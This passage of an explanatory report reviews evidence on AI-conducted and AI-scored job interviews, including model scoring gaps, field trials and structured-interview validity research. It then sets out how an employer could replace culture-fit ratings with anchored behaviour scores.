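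| Quality | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hireability | 76% | 80% |
| Positive impression | 77% | 80% |
| Self-promotion | 61% | 53% |
| Storytelling | 79% | 75% |

All these gaps were too large to attribute to chance except Gemini's on self-promotion. The self-promotion statements describe fairly specific behavior, such as mentioning accomplishments, which may leave less room for a general impression. But storytelling is also specific, and its gap was among the largest.

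Rao and colleagues then tested whether the scores reflected sentence length, readability, variety of vocabulary, and the use of hedging words such as "maybe" and assertive words such as "clearly". After they controlled for all of these, UK transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher on hireability and 0.83 higher on storytelling. Since the gap between the groups was typically less than about a point, the measured features don't account for most of the difference on these two qualities.

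Higher scores went with shorter sentences and, oddly, with less readable language. Rao and colleagues suggest that the models reward sophisticated vocabulary but penalize long sentences. The penalty for long sentences largely disappears on closer inspection, because the readability measure they used is

206.8 − 1.015 × words per sentence − 84.6 × syllables per word.

Adding ten words to the average sentence lowers predicted hireability by 0.14 points directly. It also lowers the readability score by about ten, which raises predicted hireability by 0.16. The two effects nearly cancel, as they do for the other three qualities, leaving an association between longer words and higher scores. Hedging and assertive words had no clear effect.

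The researchers tested the effect of names by giving each of 50 Indian transcripts eight different names that varied in gender, caste and region. GPT-4o's scores showed no significant difference by caste or region, and the small differences by gender did not hold up in a follow-up test. This result fits Karvonen and Marks's finding that name effects were small in simple prompts, but it doesn't rule out a larger effect in a prompt that describes a company.

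The models scored the original transcripts without names, so names can't explain the gap between the UK and Indian groups. Speaking style or the content of the answers might. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23 from one university, while half of the UK group were 30 or older, so many UK participants probably had more work experience to describe. Transcription errors may also have affected the Indian group more. No human recruiters scored the answers for comparison, so the study can't show how much of the gap was unfair.

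To help separate these explanations, researchers could rewrite an Indian transcript in the style of a UK one, keeping every fact, and see whether the score rises. They could also keep the style and remove a job-related fact, such as an example of handling an angry customer. If removing that fact barely changes the score, the model is overlooking what the employer needs to know, even if it treats every name and accent alike.

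## What have field trials of AI interviews shown?

Field trials have shown that AI can conduct a structured interview for an entry-level job at least as well as a recruiter, and that AI ratings of specific skills can help recruiters pick stronger finalists. None of the three large trials tested a rating of cultural fit, so they don't show that AI can judge it.

The trials automated different parts of the interview. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment in the Philippines, an AI voice agent asked the questions and human recruiters did all the scoring. On the micro1 platform, which Aka and colleagues studied, AI did both. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) studied recorded interviews, in which applicants answer a fixed list of questions with no interviewer. AI and professional recruiters then scored the same recordings separately.

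| Trial | Who asked the questions | Who scored the answers | Outcome | Closest thing to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Henkel | AI or a recruiter | Recruiters | Offers, job starts, a month in the job | Recruiters' guess at who would soon quit |
| Aka and colleagues | AI | AI | Passing a final interview with a manager | A soft skills rating |
| Avery and colleagues | A recording platform | AI and recruiters | A new job within a year, at any employer | Ratings of adaptability and similar traits |

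### More offers and more people starting work

Between March and June 2025, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to three groups: 40,103 applicants got an interview with an AI agent, 13,557 got one with a human recruiter, and 13,396 could choose. The jobs were in customer service for large American and European companies and paid about $280 to $435 a month. The agent told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a recruiter would make the decision. Recruiters based that decision on the interview and a 30-minute test of English and reasoning.

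The firm's recruiters were pessimistic. In a survey, 61% expected AI-led interviews to be of lower quality, and 48% expected the people hired through them to be less likely to stay. The results went the other way:

| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
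| Were still employed a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

All three differences are too large to attribute to chance. They also include everyone assigned to the AI agent, even those who refused to talk to it or whose calls failed.

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews produced about 54 employees who stayed a month, compared with 46 from the human interviews. The increase came from recruiters making more offers and from more of the people who accepted an offer starting work (73% against 69%). Among people who started the job, 82% stayed a month in both groups. An article from the University of Chicago's business school, *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, describes a 6% gain in retention among people who started the job, but by the study's own counts, the 6% applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started.

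Equal retention is still a good result, because the extra hires should have left sooner if recruiters had simply lowered their standards for applicants who spoke to the AI. But this is a weak test, because the extra hires made up only about 15% of those who started work in the AI group. If 70% of them had stayed a month instead of 82%, retention for the whole group would have fallen by less than two percentage points, and the trial could easily have missed a drop that small.

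In the July 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel still report 12% more offers and higher job starts and retention. They now also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired. The retention gain is 18% instead of 17% in a commentary on a January 2026 version, *When Consistency Beats Intelligence*, so the main results have barely changed between versions.

Recruiters considered applicants' customer service experience, spoken English, salary expectations and risk of leaving soon. The firm did not ask them to judge cultural fit. The risk of leaving is the closest of the four to fit, since people who share their employer's values tend to stay longer. But the recruiters judged that risk themselves, so an employer can't cite this trial as evidence for a product in which AI rates fit.

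The result may also depend on the job. Jabarian told Chicago Booth that current voice AI is probably best suited to high-volume, structured roles. He accepted an unpaid position as the firm's Chief AI Economist in August 2025, after the study was complete.

### Why did the AI interviews lead to more offers?

Jabarian and Henkel analyzed 34,109 interview transcripts. Half of the AI agent's interviews covered at least ten of the 14 topics in the interview guide, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. According to *When Consistency Beats Intelligence*, the agent also kept more closely to the guide's order and wording, while still adapting its questions to each applicant. The 2026 version of the study calls this combination "controlled variance". Recruiters can compare applicants more easily if they all answer roughly the same questions.

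Part of the gap in topics comes from interviews that ended early. Recruiters cut about 25% of their interviews short because the applicant didn't meet a requirement, such as living close enough to the workplace. The agent did this in about 7% of its interviews. Ending early saves time when the applicant is unsuitable, but it also prevents a later answer from changing the recruiter's mind. The transcripts don't show how many of these early rejections were mistakes.

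Applicants also spoke differently in AI-led interviews. In human-led interviews, applicants were more likely to get an offer if the conversation had many exchanges and they used a rich vocabulary and complex sentences. They were less likely to get one if they asked many questions or often gave short signals of attention, such as "uh-huh". AI-led interviews had more of the features associated with offers and fewer of those associated with rejection. Jabarian and Henkel concluded that the AI agent draws out more information relevant to hiring.

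"Relevant" here means that the information predicted recruiters' offers, not necessarily good work. If recruiters are too easily impressed by vocabulary, an interviewer that elicits more of it will increase offers without improving the hires. Once the researchers accounted for test scores, the recruiter, the job and other differences, the number of topics no longer clearly predicted offers, but whether the interview was comprehensive (with a natural opening and close and at least eight topics) still did.

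There is another possible explanation, because the experiment changed both who conducted the interview and whether the recruiter scoring it had taken part. Recruiters gave the AI-led interviews slightly higher scores, averaging 2.01 on the three-point scale against 1.90 for their own, entirely because they gave fewer applicants the lowest score. They may have learned more from the AI's interviews, or they may be more generous to someone they have only listened to. The firm could distinguish between these explanations by having some recruiters score interviews that their colleagues conducted.

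The second explanation would matter for fit, because human interviewers' fit ratings depend heavily on how much they like the candidate. A recruiter who reviews a recording has no rapport with the applicant to protect and no reason to skip a hard question. Jabarian and Henkel did not test whether reviewing recordings instead of conducting interviews made recruiters less biased toward people like themselves.

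Recruiters also gave less weight to the AI's interviews. When recruiters led the interview themselves, an applicant whose interview score was one standard deviation higher was 10 percentage points more likely to get an offer. When the AI led it, the difference was 7 points, and recruiters relied more on the English test. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reported that recruiters needed about twice as long to review an AI-led interview as one led by a human. Applicants got their interviews sooner but then waited longer for the review.

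### When AI also scores the answers

The experiments on micro1 come closer to the product many employers want, because the AI both asked the questions and rated each candidate's skills. In the first, Aka and colleagues advertised four technical jobs and invited all 4,323 applicants to an AI interview, which 1,108 completed. Some recruiters saw each candidate's résumé, a résumé score and the AI's report, while others saw only the résumé and score. Both groups then chose finalists for an interview with a hiring manager, who did not know which group had chosen each finalist.

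If no-shows count as failures, 46% of the finalists chosen with the AI report passed, compared with 29% of those chosen without it. This is strong evidence that the report contained useful information, because every candidate had completed the interview and only the recruiters' information differed. The size of the benefit is much less certain because there were only 140 finalists. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage points.

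In the second experiment, Aka and colleagues randomly assigned 34,493 applicants for a junior software job either to the usual process or to one that began with an AI interview. (An earlier version of the paper reported 36,862 applicants.) Recruiters chose just 35 finalists from each group, so the main result is a comparison of 19 passes with 12. If the AI interview made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. Adjusting for the finalists' résumé scores and other characteristics gives a larger and clearer gap of 26 percentage points.

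Aka and colleagues also used the platform's past records to find where the AI's ratings helped most. They trained one model to predict who would pass the final interview from conventional information, such as résumé scores, and another that also used the AI's ratings. They then measured how often each model ranked a randomly chosen candidate who passed above one who failed. Adding the AI's ratings raised this rate from 62% to 79% for junior jobs and from 78% to 86% for other jobs. Interviews seem to help most when candidates have short careers and their résumés contain little useful information.

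The AI rated candidates on skills such as React and JavaScript, two tools for building websites. In the second experiment, about 21% of those who completed the interview got the AI's lowest rating for a required skill they had listed on their résumé. An outside developer read 60 transcripts and judged whether each candidate had shown any ability in three required skills. The developer agreed with the AI in 96% of cases, and in every disagreement the AI was more lenient.

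That result is hard to apply to cultural fit. Two developers who hear the same explanation of JavaScript can largely agree on whether it is right, but to judge "culture fit" they would first need to agree on what the employer means by it. micro1's standard for passing did include a rating of soft skills, but the outside developer didn't check it. The hiring managers may have considered fit in the final interview, but the data show only whether each finalist passed.

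### Did anyone check the scores against later work?

Researchers were scoring interviews by computer long before current language models. *Automated Analysis and Prediction of Job Interview Performance* (2015) used recordings of 69 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in mock interviews with career counselors. The students answered five general questions without a job description, so the recordings can't be used to judge how well anyone suited a particular job or company.

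Aka and colleagues cite this research as evidence that machine scoring can be about as reliable as human raters. They also cite a 2022 study by Hickman and colleagues, which assessed personality from automated video interviews. But a reliable score may still not predict anything about work, and a personality score measures fit only if the employer knows which personalities suit the organization.

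Avery and colleagues compared AI and human scores with what happened to applicants afterward. They advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States. Applicants described past situations, such as a time they were overwhelmed, and the platform's AI rated communication, adaptability, dependability and other qualities from the transcript alone. Its developers had trained it on more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts, so its training labels were the experts' opinions about specific qualities. Avery and colleagues write that the interviews were meant "to assess candidate quality and not fit".

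Four professional recruiters scored the same interviews as the AI, using the same criteria. Their scores correlated at 0.43 with the AI's and, on a sample that all four rated, at 0.66 with one another's. The AI was therefore not copying these recruiters. A validation based only on agreement with recruiters might have counted this against the AI.

About a year later, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn. The table shows the percentage-point change in the chance of each outcome for a score one standard deviation higher.

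| Outcome on LinkedIn | AI score | Recruiters' score |
|---|---|---|
| New job or role | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| Work found by a previously unemployed applicant | 7.9 | 1.2 |
| A senior job title | 6.1 | −1.2 |

The AI predicted every outcome better than the recruiters did, but its predictions were still weak. For a new job or role, the figures amount to correlations of about 0.14 for the AI and 0.08 for the recruiters. When the researchers included both scores in the same calculation, the AI's lead for this outcome was only borderline statistically significant. The lead was clearer for seniority, but people with senior titles after a year may already have had them when they applied.

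A new job is also a questionable criterion, because it shows that an employer chose the applicant or that the applicant changed roles, not how well the person works. Someone who interviews well will tend to get a high AI score and impress the next employer, even if they are ordinary at the job. None of the three trials tested whether an AI's interview score predicts job performance. Jabarian and Henkel measured retention and productivity, but their AI gave no scores.

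The study suggests a weakness in how people score interviews. The recruiters' scores for later questions correlated above 0.80 with their score for the first, although each question was supposed to test a different quality. The AI's correlations were around 0.5. Good candidates might give good answers to all five questions, and random error could explain the AI's lower correlations. But adding the later questions improved the AI's prediction of who would find a new job and barely improved the recruiters' prediction. This supports the researchers' view that the recruiters formed an early impression and kept to it. A fit rating is this kind of overall impression, so separate ratings of specific qualities may lose less information than a fit rating does.

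### Different shortlists for men and women

The two sets of scores would also have produced different shortlists. Men made up 59% of the applicants who completed the recorded interview, 63% of the recruiters' top group and 48% of the AI's top quarter. Black, Hispanic and other underrepresented applicants made up 32% of those who completed it, 30% of the recruiters' top group and 37% of the AI's top quarter.

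Avery and colleagues present this as a gain for diversity, and for many employers it would be. It could also be a legal concern, because these percentages imply that the AI's shortlist would have an impact ratio of about 0.65 for men, well below the 0.80 warning level. The recruiters' shortlist would have a ratio of about 0.84 for women, but neither ratio shows which shortlist was fairer.

The AI's scores predicted applicants' later careers about equally well for both sexes. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out bias, because a score can rank applicants accurately within each sex while giving everyone of one sex a few points too many.

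### Who drops out?

Scores exist only for people who finish the interview, and many don't. Avery and colleagues randomly varied what applicants had to do next. Of those who only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85% continued, compared with 68% of those who had to attend a live video interview with a person and 40% of those who had to record answers alone. The live group had 94 people, so its figure is less precise, but the gap between live and recorded interviews is too large to be chance.

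Most of this loss seems to come from the recorded format rather than from AI scoring. Telling applicants that AI instead of people would score their answers lowered completion by 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Asking for video instead of audio lowered it by 6 points. An employer would therefore keep more applicants by replacing video with audio than by hiring people to score the answers.

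The recorded interview put off strong applicants about as much as applicants overall. Among those with résumé scores in the top tenth, 92% continued when they only had to click a link, but only 44% completed the recorded interview. Women were about 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete it, although they were about equally likely to click the link.

To find out why, the researchers asked 606 people with suitable backgrounds to imagine being invited to one of the two kinds of interview. Those who imagined a recorded interview guessed that the employer had invited 35% of applicants, while those who imagined a live one guessed 21%. The recorded-interview group also rated the process as less fair (6.6 out of 10, compared with 7.8). People who held either belief said they were less likely to take part, while discomfort with technology did not clearly matter. An employer could test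 whether inviting fewer people, and telling them so, increases participation.

Many applicants also do not complete live AI interviews. On micro1, 75% of the applicants invited in the second experiment never completed the 30- to 40-minute interview. Those who did spent about 4,170 hours on it in total, while recruiters saved an estimated 78 hours. In the Philippines, where a full interview took 10 to 20 minutes, about 5% of applicants assigned to the AI ended the interview because they did not want to talk to it, and technical failures disrupted the interviews of another 7%.

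Completing an AI interview may partly reflect commitment, but it also depends on free time. Five months after applying, 21% of the people who completed the micro1 interview and failed it listed a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16% of those who never completed it. Aka and colleagues suggest that those who finished were searching harder. But Carla, who goes home after work to look after her father, might want the job badly and still struggle to find 40 quiet minutes. If an employer counted her unfinished interview as a lack of interest in the company, it would bring lifestyle back into the judgment of fit, even without asking about it.

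### How candidates react to an AI interviewer

When applicants in the Philippines could choose between an AI and a human interviewer, 78% of those who made a choice picked the AI. Convenience was probably a large part of the reason, since the AI could interview them at any time. Applicants who chose the AI scored somewhat lower on the English and reasoning tests than those who chose a person.

An employer could use that difference against applicants. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Jabarian built with the economist Pëllumb Reshidi from the trial's data. In the model, applicants gain overall and the firm loses if it ignores which interviewer they choose. The firm hires more accurately if it treats the choice as information about ability, but weaker applicants then do worse than if it had assigned interviewers at random. A firm that offers a choice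 for convenience should therefore tell applicants whether the choice will affect their assessment.

Applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally overall, although they found the AI less natural. Of those assigned to the AI, 3.3% (62 of 1,880) said they had felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 6.0% (22 of 368) of those assigned to a recruiter. (The 2025 version of the paper gives lower group totals, which seem to count only the people who answered no.) At the AI group's rate, the recruiter group would have made 12 reports, so the difference amounts to only about ten people. It could still reflect a real advantage of talking to software that asks everyone similar questions. Only 14% of the applicants who received the survey completed it.

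The question was also about how applicants felt during the process, so the answers can't show whether the hiring decisions treated men and women more equally. Human recruiters made those decisions in both groups. Other research suggests applicants care about having a person involved. Zhao and Wei cite two studies in which applicants reacted better to an employer when a manager reviewed an AI's rejection.

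Candidates also behave differently with an AI interviewer. Applicants in the Philippines asked fewer questions, used fewer filler words and spoke more directly with the AI, according to Chicago Booth. This makes it risky to apply the standards of human interviews to AI ones. A recruiter might reasonably take an applicant's questions about the team as a sign of interest in the company. But if applicants ask fewer questions simply because the interviewer is an AI, software that scores curiosity would give them lower scores because of the employer's choice of interviewer.

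## What can an AI interviewer score in place of a general fit rating?

An AI interviewer can score specific behaviors that the job requires, using the same questions and rating scale for every candidate. These interviews predict job performance better than free conversation does, and probably better than fit ratings do. An employer that cares about its culture can ask about the parts of it that affect people's work.

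### The evidence for structured interviews

In 1998 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarized how well different hiring methods predict job performance, and their figures became the standard. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argued that many such estimates were too high, typically by 0.10 to 0.20. Structured interviews ranked first on its revised list. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared the old and new figures.

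| Method | Validity, 1998 | Revised validity | Lower 80% credibility value | White–Black gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.32 |

The credibility value is the level that 90% of true correlations should exceed. The last column shows how many standard deviations White candidates' average score is above Black candidates' average.

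Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, 64 of every 100 people who score in the top half on structured interviews would be above-median performers, compared with 56 for unstructured interviews. Results vary widely between settings, so Sackett and colleagues suggest reading the 0.42 correlation for structured interviews as "plus or minus .24". Even so, the low end, 0.18, is slightly above the 0.15 average that Arthur and colleagues found for fit.

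Structuring an interview doesn't eliminate group differences. If an employer sets a cutoff that 16% of Black candidates pass, the gaps in the table would produce an impact ratio of about 0.72 for a structured interview and 0.64 for an unstructured one. Both are below the 0.80 warning level.

### Why the earlier estimates were too high

The dispute is about how to correct for range restriction. The usual formula is

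corrected *r* = *rU* / √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1)),

where *r* is the observed correlation and *U* is the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among employees. If the observed correlation is 0.30 and applicants' scores are 1.5 times as spread out, the corrected value is 0.43. If they are only 1.06 times as spread out, it is 0.32.

When an employer hires on a test, it rejects low scorers, so *U* can be large. But in about 80% of the studies in these meta-analyses, researchers gave the test to current employees, whom the firm had usually hired by other means. Earlier meta-analysts often took *U* from studies of applicants and applied it to all the other studies.

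The correction should be much smaller for current employees unless the firm's original hiring method closely resembled the test. Suppose a firm hired the top tenth of applicants on another measure. If that measure correlates 0.30 with the test, the spread of test scores shrinks by only about 4%. It shrinks by 11% for a correlation of 0.50 and by 23% for 0.70. Researchers rarely know how a firm chose its staff, so Sackett and colleagues prefer not to correct without a sound estimate of *U*.

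Critics objected that current employees can be a narrow group too, because some weak performers have left and some strong ones have been promoted. They pointed to studies that found similar correlations for applicants and employees, and argued that a deliberately cautious estimate is still biased. Much of the argument concerned an old government dataset on mental ability tests, in which the estimated *U* was about 1.5.

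In *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues answered that what matters is whether the firm used the test to hire. They cited a 1984 meta-analysis in which mental ability tests had an observed correlation of 0.34 among current employees, 0.30 among applicants when the firm ignored the scores, and 0.26 when it used them to hire. They also applied a similar method to a newer, similarly sized set of the government data and got a *U* of 1.06. They agreed that researchers should correct for range restriction when they have the information to do so.

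Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "considered estimation" versus "conservative estimation"*, have since proposed different methods for ranking predictors. *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation* (Sackett, Berry and colleagues, 2025) describes two main objections to the ranking. The first is that it compares corrected figures with uncorrected ones. The second is that it compares methods, such as interviews, with qualities that an interview could measure, such as mental ability.

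These objections matter more for whether interviews beat mental ability tests than for whether interviews should be structured. *The Structured Employment Interview* (Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues, 2014) counted twelve meta-analyses, all favoring structured interviews. The size of their advantage in validity is less certain. It is 0.23 in the revised figures, but 0.11 in a 1994 meta-analysis cited by Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt (2012), which found validities of 0.44 for structured interviews and 0.33 for unstructured ones.

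Sackett and colleagues' figures do not cover AI interviews, but *Psychometric properties of automated video interview competency assessments* provides some direct evidence. Its machine-scored ratings of general work skills had an average uncorrected validity of 0.24 across five organizations, with only small differences between groups. But ratings of different skills correlated 0.58 with each other on average, so the software may have been partly scoring a general impression. An employer who replaces one fit rating with five behavior scores should check that they don't all measure the same thing.

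### What structure consists of

Levashina and colleagues list 15 features that make an interview structured, including questions based on a study of the job, a separate rating for each answer, and limits on follow-up questions. The 104 interviews they examined, from research published between 1997 and 2010, had about six of these features on average. Only 19% included detailed notes, 13% used the same interviewer for every candidate, and 11% combined the ratings with a formula instead of a person's judgment.

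Software can do those three things at almost no extra cost. But it can't determine what an employer should ask, and asking a badly chosen question consistently doesn't improve it. Most of the work is therefore in choosing the questions before the first interview.

### From the job to a list of behaviors

A specification for the interviewer should begin with a job analysis, a study of what people in the job do and what they need in order to do it well. Without one, "fit" can mean whatever an individual manager believes it to be, as the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology warned about "merit" in *The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2025).

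OPM's *Structured Interviews* (2008), a guide from the US government's personnel agency, describes one way to choose specific skills to score. Experienced employees and supervisors write down critical incidents, real examples of effective and ineffective behavior at work. Another group reads each incident and names the skill it illustrates. If the two groups disagree, or an incident seems to illustrate several skills, the employer discards it. An interview usually covers four to six of the skills that remain.

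In an invented incident at Carla's billing-software company, a product manager notices that a draft invoice leaves out a fee but doesn't tell the engineer responsible, and 40 clinics receive wrong bills. Staff could learn more about why speaking up matters from this example than from posters about openness.

The employer also has to decide what each score should predict, such as job performance, retention or conduct toward colleagues. In *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, Hough and Oswald argue that a score predicts an outcome best when both measure the same thing. They cite a study in which a test of interpersonal judgment predicted performance at medical schools that focused on patient care, but not at those that focused on basic science.

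A suitable criterion for the invoice incident would be colleagues' later reports of whether the new hire raises problems in time to fix them. The company has less reason to expect this behavior to predict who stays. It should write down which outcome it expects the score to predict before it has any results. Otherwise, it could test several outcomes and advertise whichever one happened to correlate with the score.

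### Turning "we are direct" into a score

Suppose the company's careers page includes the value "we are direct." It could mean that staff are blunt, that they talk a lot in meetings or that they tell colleagues about mistakes. Only the last of these would have helped the 40 clinics. The behavior to score is therefore: *when you find a fault in a colleague's work, you tell that colleague promptly and specifically, and make sure someone deals with it.*

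The AI interviewer could ask, "Tell me about the last time you found a problem in a colleague's work. What was the problem, what did you do, and what happened?" OPM recommends words such as "most," "last" and "worst" to help candidates pick one occasion, but these words produce different evidence. Huffcutt and Murphy point out in *Structured interviews* that a question can draw out either a candidate's typical behavior or their best, and that the two are only weakly related. "The last time" is better here because the company wants to know what the candidate usually does.

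The question is also about work rather than character in general, and Sackett and colleagues' revised figures suggest that this helps. General measures of extraversion had a validity of 0.11, compared with 0.21 for measures of extraversion at work. For emotional stability, the figures were 0.09 and 0.23.

The answer then needs an anchored rating scale, which describes what each score looks like. OPM recommends five to seven levels. Its experts draft sample answers for each level separately and keep the ones they agree on. The company's scale might be:

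| Score | What the candidate did |
|---|---|
| 5 | Told the colleague in time to prevent harm, gave specific evidence, and checked that someone had fixed the fault |
| 4 | Told the colleague in time and gave specific evidence, but did not check the result |
| 3 | Told the colleague, but too late or too vaguely for them to act on it easily |
| 2 | Hinted at the fault, or complained about it only to other people |
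| 1 | Said nothing, or attacked the colleague instead of describing the fault |

Carla might answer, "Our price page left out a setup fee. I sent the designer the contract clause that afternoon. She added the fee before launch, and I checked the page the next day." This answer deserves a 5, although it is short and Carla is reserved. Another candidate might talk fluently for three minutes about a passion for honest feedback but, when asked for an example, describe hinting to a colleague that a report "could be stronger." That answer deserves a 2, though a general rating of directness could easily have ranked it above Carla's.

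OPM tells interviewers to treat the sample answers as a guide, because candidates' experiences differ. For example, a candidate who reported a safety fault to a manager because the colleague was away did more than complain behind the colleague's back. So the model should quote the candidate's words that support each score, and send any answer the scale doesn't cover to a person.

Some candidates have never faced a comparable situation. For them, the company could use situational questions, also covered in OPM's guide, which describe a problem and ask what the candidate would do. It could ask someone applying for a first job how they would handle the faulty invoice. Sackett and colleagues could not tell from existing research whether structured interviews work as well for inexperienced candidates as for experienced ones, so the company should not assume the two kinds of question are interchangeable.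 If it uses both for one vacancy, it should at least compare how candidates score on each.

### Follow-up questions

Too much freedom to ask follow-up questions undermines structure, because some candidates get more help than others. Only 27% of the interviews that Levashina and colleagues examined limited follow-ups. But banning them would disadvantage candidates who may be good at the job but struggle to recall and describe past experiences under stress. According to Huffcutt and Murphy, a candidate asked about a past experience has to understand the question, search memory, compare possible examples, recall the details of one and turn it into a spoken answer.

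They suggest prompting candidates in small steps, as lawyers do to help witnesses remember. An AI interviewer could do this with a fixed rule. After the first answer, it checks whether the candidate has described the fault, the action, the timing and the result. For each missing item, it asks one prepared question, such as "When did you tell them?" If the answer is still incomplete, it moves on.

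The prepared questions must not reveal what the company wants to hear. "When did you tell them?" is acceptable once a candidate has mentioned telling the colleague, but "Did you tell them right away?" encourages the candidate to say yes. The software should also record which follow-ups each candidate received. If candidates with a certain accent receive far more follow-ups, the speech recognition may be missing parts of their answers.

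### Evidence the model should not see

A specification also needs to list what must not affect the score. For this question, the list would include hobbies, schools, family circumstances, accent, tone of voice, length of answer, and how much the candidate resembles current staff. It would also include enthusiasm for the company, unless the job analysis has shown that it matters.

Speaking ability is harder to deal with because every spoken interview depends on it. Huffcutt and Murphy give the example of an excellent tax accountant who seems distant in the interview and loses the job to a livelier but less capable candidate. In sales, speaking well may be part of the job, and the employer can give it its own question and scale. In accounting, its effect on interview scores is mostly error, so it should not raise the score for other skills.

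Telling the scoring model to follow this list isn't enough. In Hoffstedde and colleagues' experiment, removing names worked far better than telling models to ignore them. It is safer to keep forbidden evidence away from the model. Software can remove greetings and small talk, replace names and places with neutral labels, and pass on one answer at a time with only its question and scale. Scoring the answers separately also prevents a charming first answer from raising later scores. The model doesn't need the careers page, since the scale already contains everything relevant from it.

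Some forbidden evidence will still get through. A candidate may describe a problem at a women's sports club, and the answer might not make sense with the club removed. The employer will have to test whether such details change the scores.

### When to drop a value

Some values have no job-related behavior behind them. Suppose the company also says "we are passionate," and asks its staff for incidents in which passion made a difference to the work. They come up with three:

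| What staff describe | What it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague stayed late to restore the billing system | Dependability | Score dependability |
| A colleague speaks with great excitement in meetings | A personal style | Drop it |
| A colleague never misses the Friday climbing trip | A lifestyle | Drop it |

Once the interview has a separate question about dependability, nothing about passion is left to score, so the AI interviewer should not rate it. The company can keep the word on its careers page. If managers still feel that a candidate "lacks passion," they should have to say which required behavior was missing.

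A value can also be relevant to the work but useless for choosing between candidates. OPM suggests keeping only the skills that best distinguish successful performers. If the company's best and worst product managers are equally polite to customers, a question about politeness probably won't help it find the best ones. The company may still want to exclude abusive candidates, but it can do that with a minimum standard instead of a ranking.

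Other behaviors are easy to teach. OPM's job analysis identifies which skills a person needs on the first day. The billing company wants its staff to write decisions down, but a new employee could learn its template in an afternoon. Rewarding candidates who already do this would favor people from similar companies and save only an afternoon of training. If the habit takes months to develop, the company has a better reason to score it.

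Serious dishonesty with customers is rare, so a company might see few incidents, but a single one could lose the company a client. Its managers should consider how much harm the lack of a behavior could do, as well as how often it causes problems.

### How much does a fit rating add?

An employer might still want to add a fit rating to the behavior scores. The employer can first calculate the rating's incremental validity, which is how much the rating improves the prediction over the behavior scores alone.

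Put every score on the same scale, with a standard deviation of 1, and give each a weight. A weighted composite is the sum of the weighted scores. Its validity and group gap are

validity = **w**′**r** / √(**w**′**Rw**)

gap = **w**′**d** / √(**w**′**Rw**).

**w** is the list of weights, **r** the validities, **d** the group gaps and **R** the table of correlations between the scores. **w**′**r** is the sum of each weight times its validity. The denominator is the composite's standard deviation, which for two scores with correlation *c* equals √(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + 2*w*₁*w*₂*c*).

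In an invented example, a behavior score has a validity of 0.40 and a group gap of 0.20, a fit rating has a validity of 0.15 and a group gap of 0.45, and the two correlate at 0.30. If both are standardized and added with equal weights, the sum has a standard deviation of √2.6, or 1.61. The composite's validity is 0.55/1.61 = 0.34, and its group gap is 0.65/1.61 = 0.40.

| Composite | Validity | Group gap | Impact ratio |
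|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior score alone | 0.400 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Equal weights | 0.341 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Weights with the highest validity | 0.401 | 0.23 | 0.72 |

The impact ratios again assume a cutoff that 16% of the lower-scoring group pass. Adding the fit rating with equal weight makes the prediction worse and doubles the gap between groups. The best possible weights, which give fit about a twelfth of the weight of behavior, also widen the gap, and they raise validity by only 0.001, which would be impossible to detect in practice.

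The fit rating adds so little because the behavior score already contains most of what fit can predict. If fit were related to performance only through its overlap with behavior, its validity would be 0.12, which is the correlation between the two scores (0.30) times the behavior score's validity (0.40). Only the remaining 0.03 of the fit rating's validity is new information. If the two scores were uncorrelated, combining them with the best weights would raise validity to 0.43, so an employer who believes its fit rating measures something different should check that correlation first.

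The result also depends on the criterion. Arthur and colleagues found a corrected correlation of 0.38 between fit in values and turnover. If the behavior score has a validity of only 0.15 for retention, and the two measures still correlate at 0.30, the best composite has a validity of 0.382, so here the behavior score adds almost nothing. But the 0.38 comes from a few studies of measured values, not from an interviewer's impression. An employer that wants to reduce turnover should therefore consider a proper measure of values before it considers a fit rating.

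Equal weights do much less harm when the scores are similarly useful. Two behavior scores with validities of 0.35 and 0.25 and a correlation of 0.40 give a composite validity of 0.36 with equal weights and 0.37 with the best weights. The question-and-answer page in OPM's *Structured Interviews* recommends equal weights unless the employer has documented a reason for others. That advice is sensible for behaviors from the same job analysis, but it doesn't justify giving a fit rating equal weight.

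### Trading validity against group gaps

Dropping the fit rating in this example is an easy choice because it lowers validity very little. The choice is harder when a score adds useful information but also widens the gap. Mental ability tests are the usual example. Suppose an employer combines one with a structured interview. The calculation uses the revised figures of Sackett and colleagues and an invented correlation of 0.20 between the two scores.

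| Weight on ability, if the interview's weight is 1 | Validity | White–Black gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
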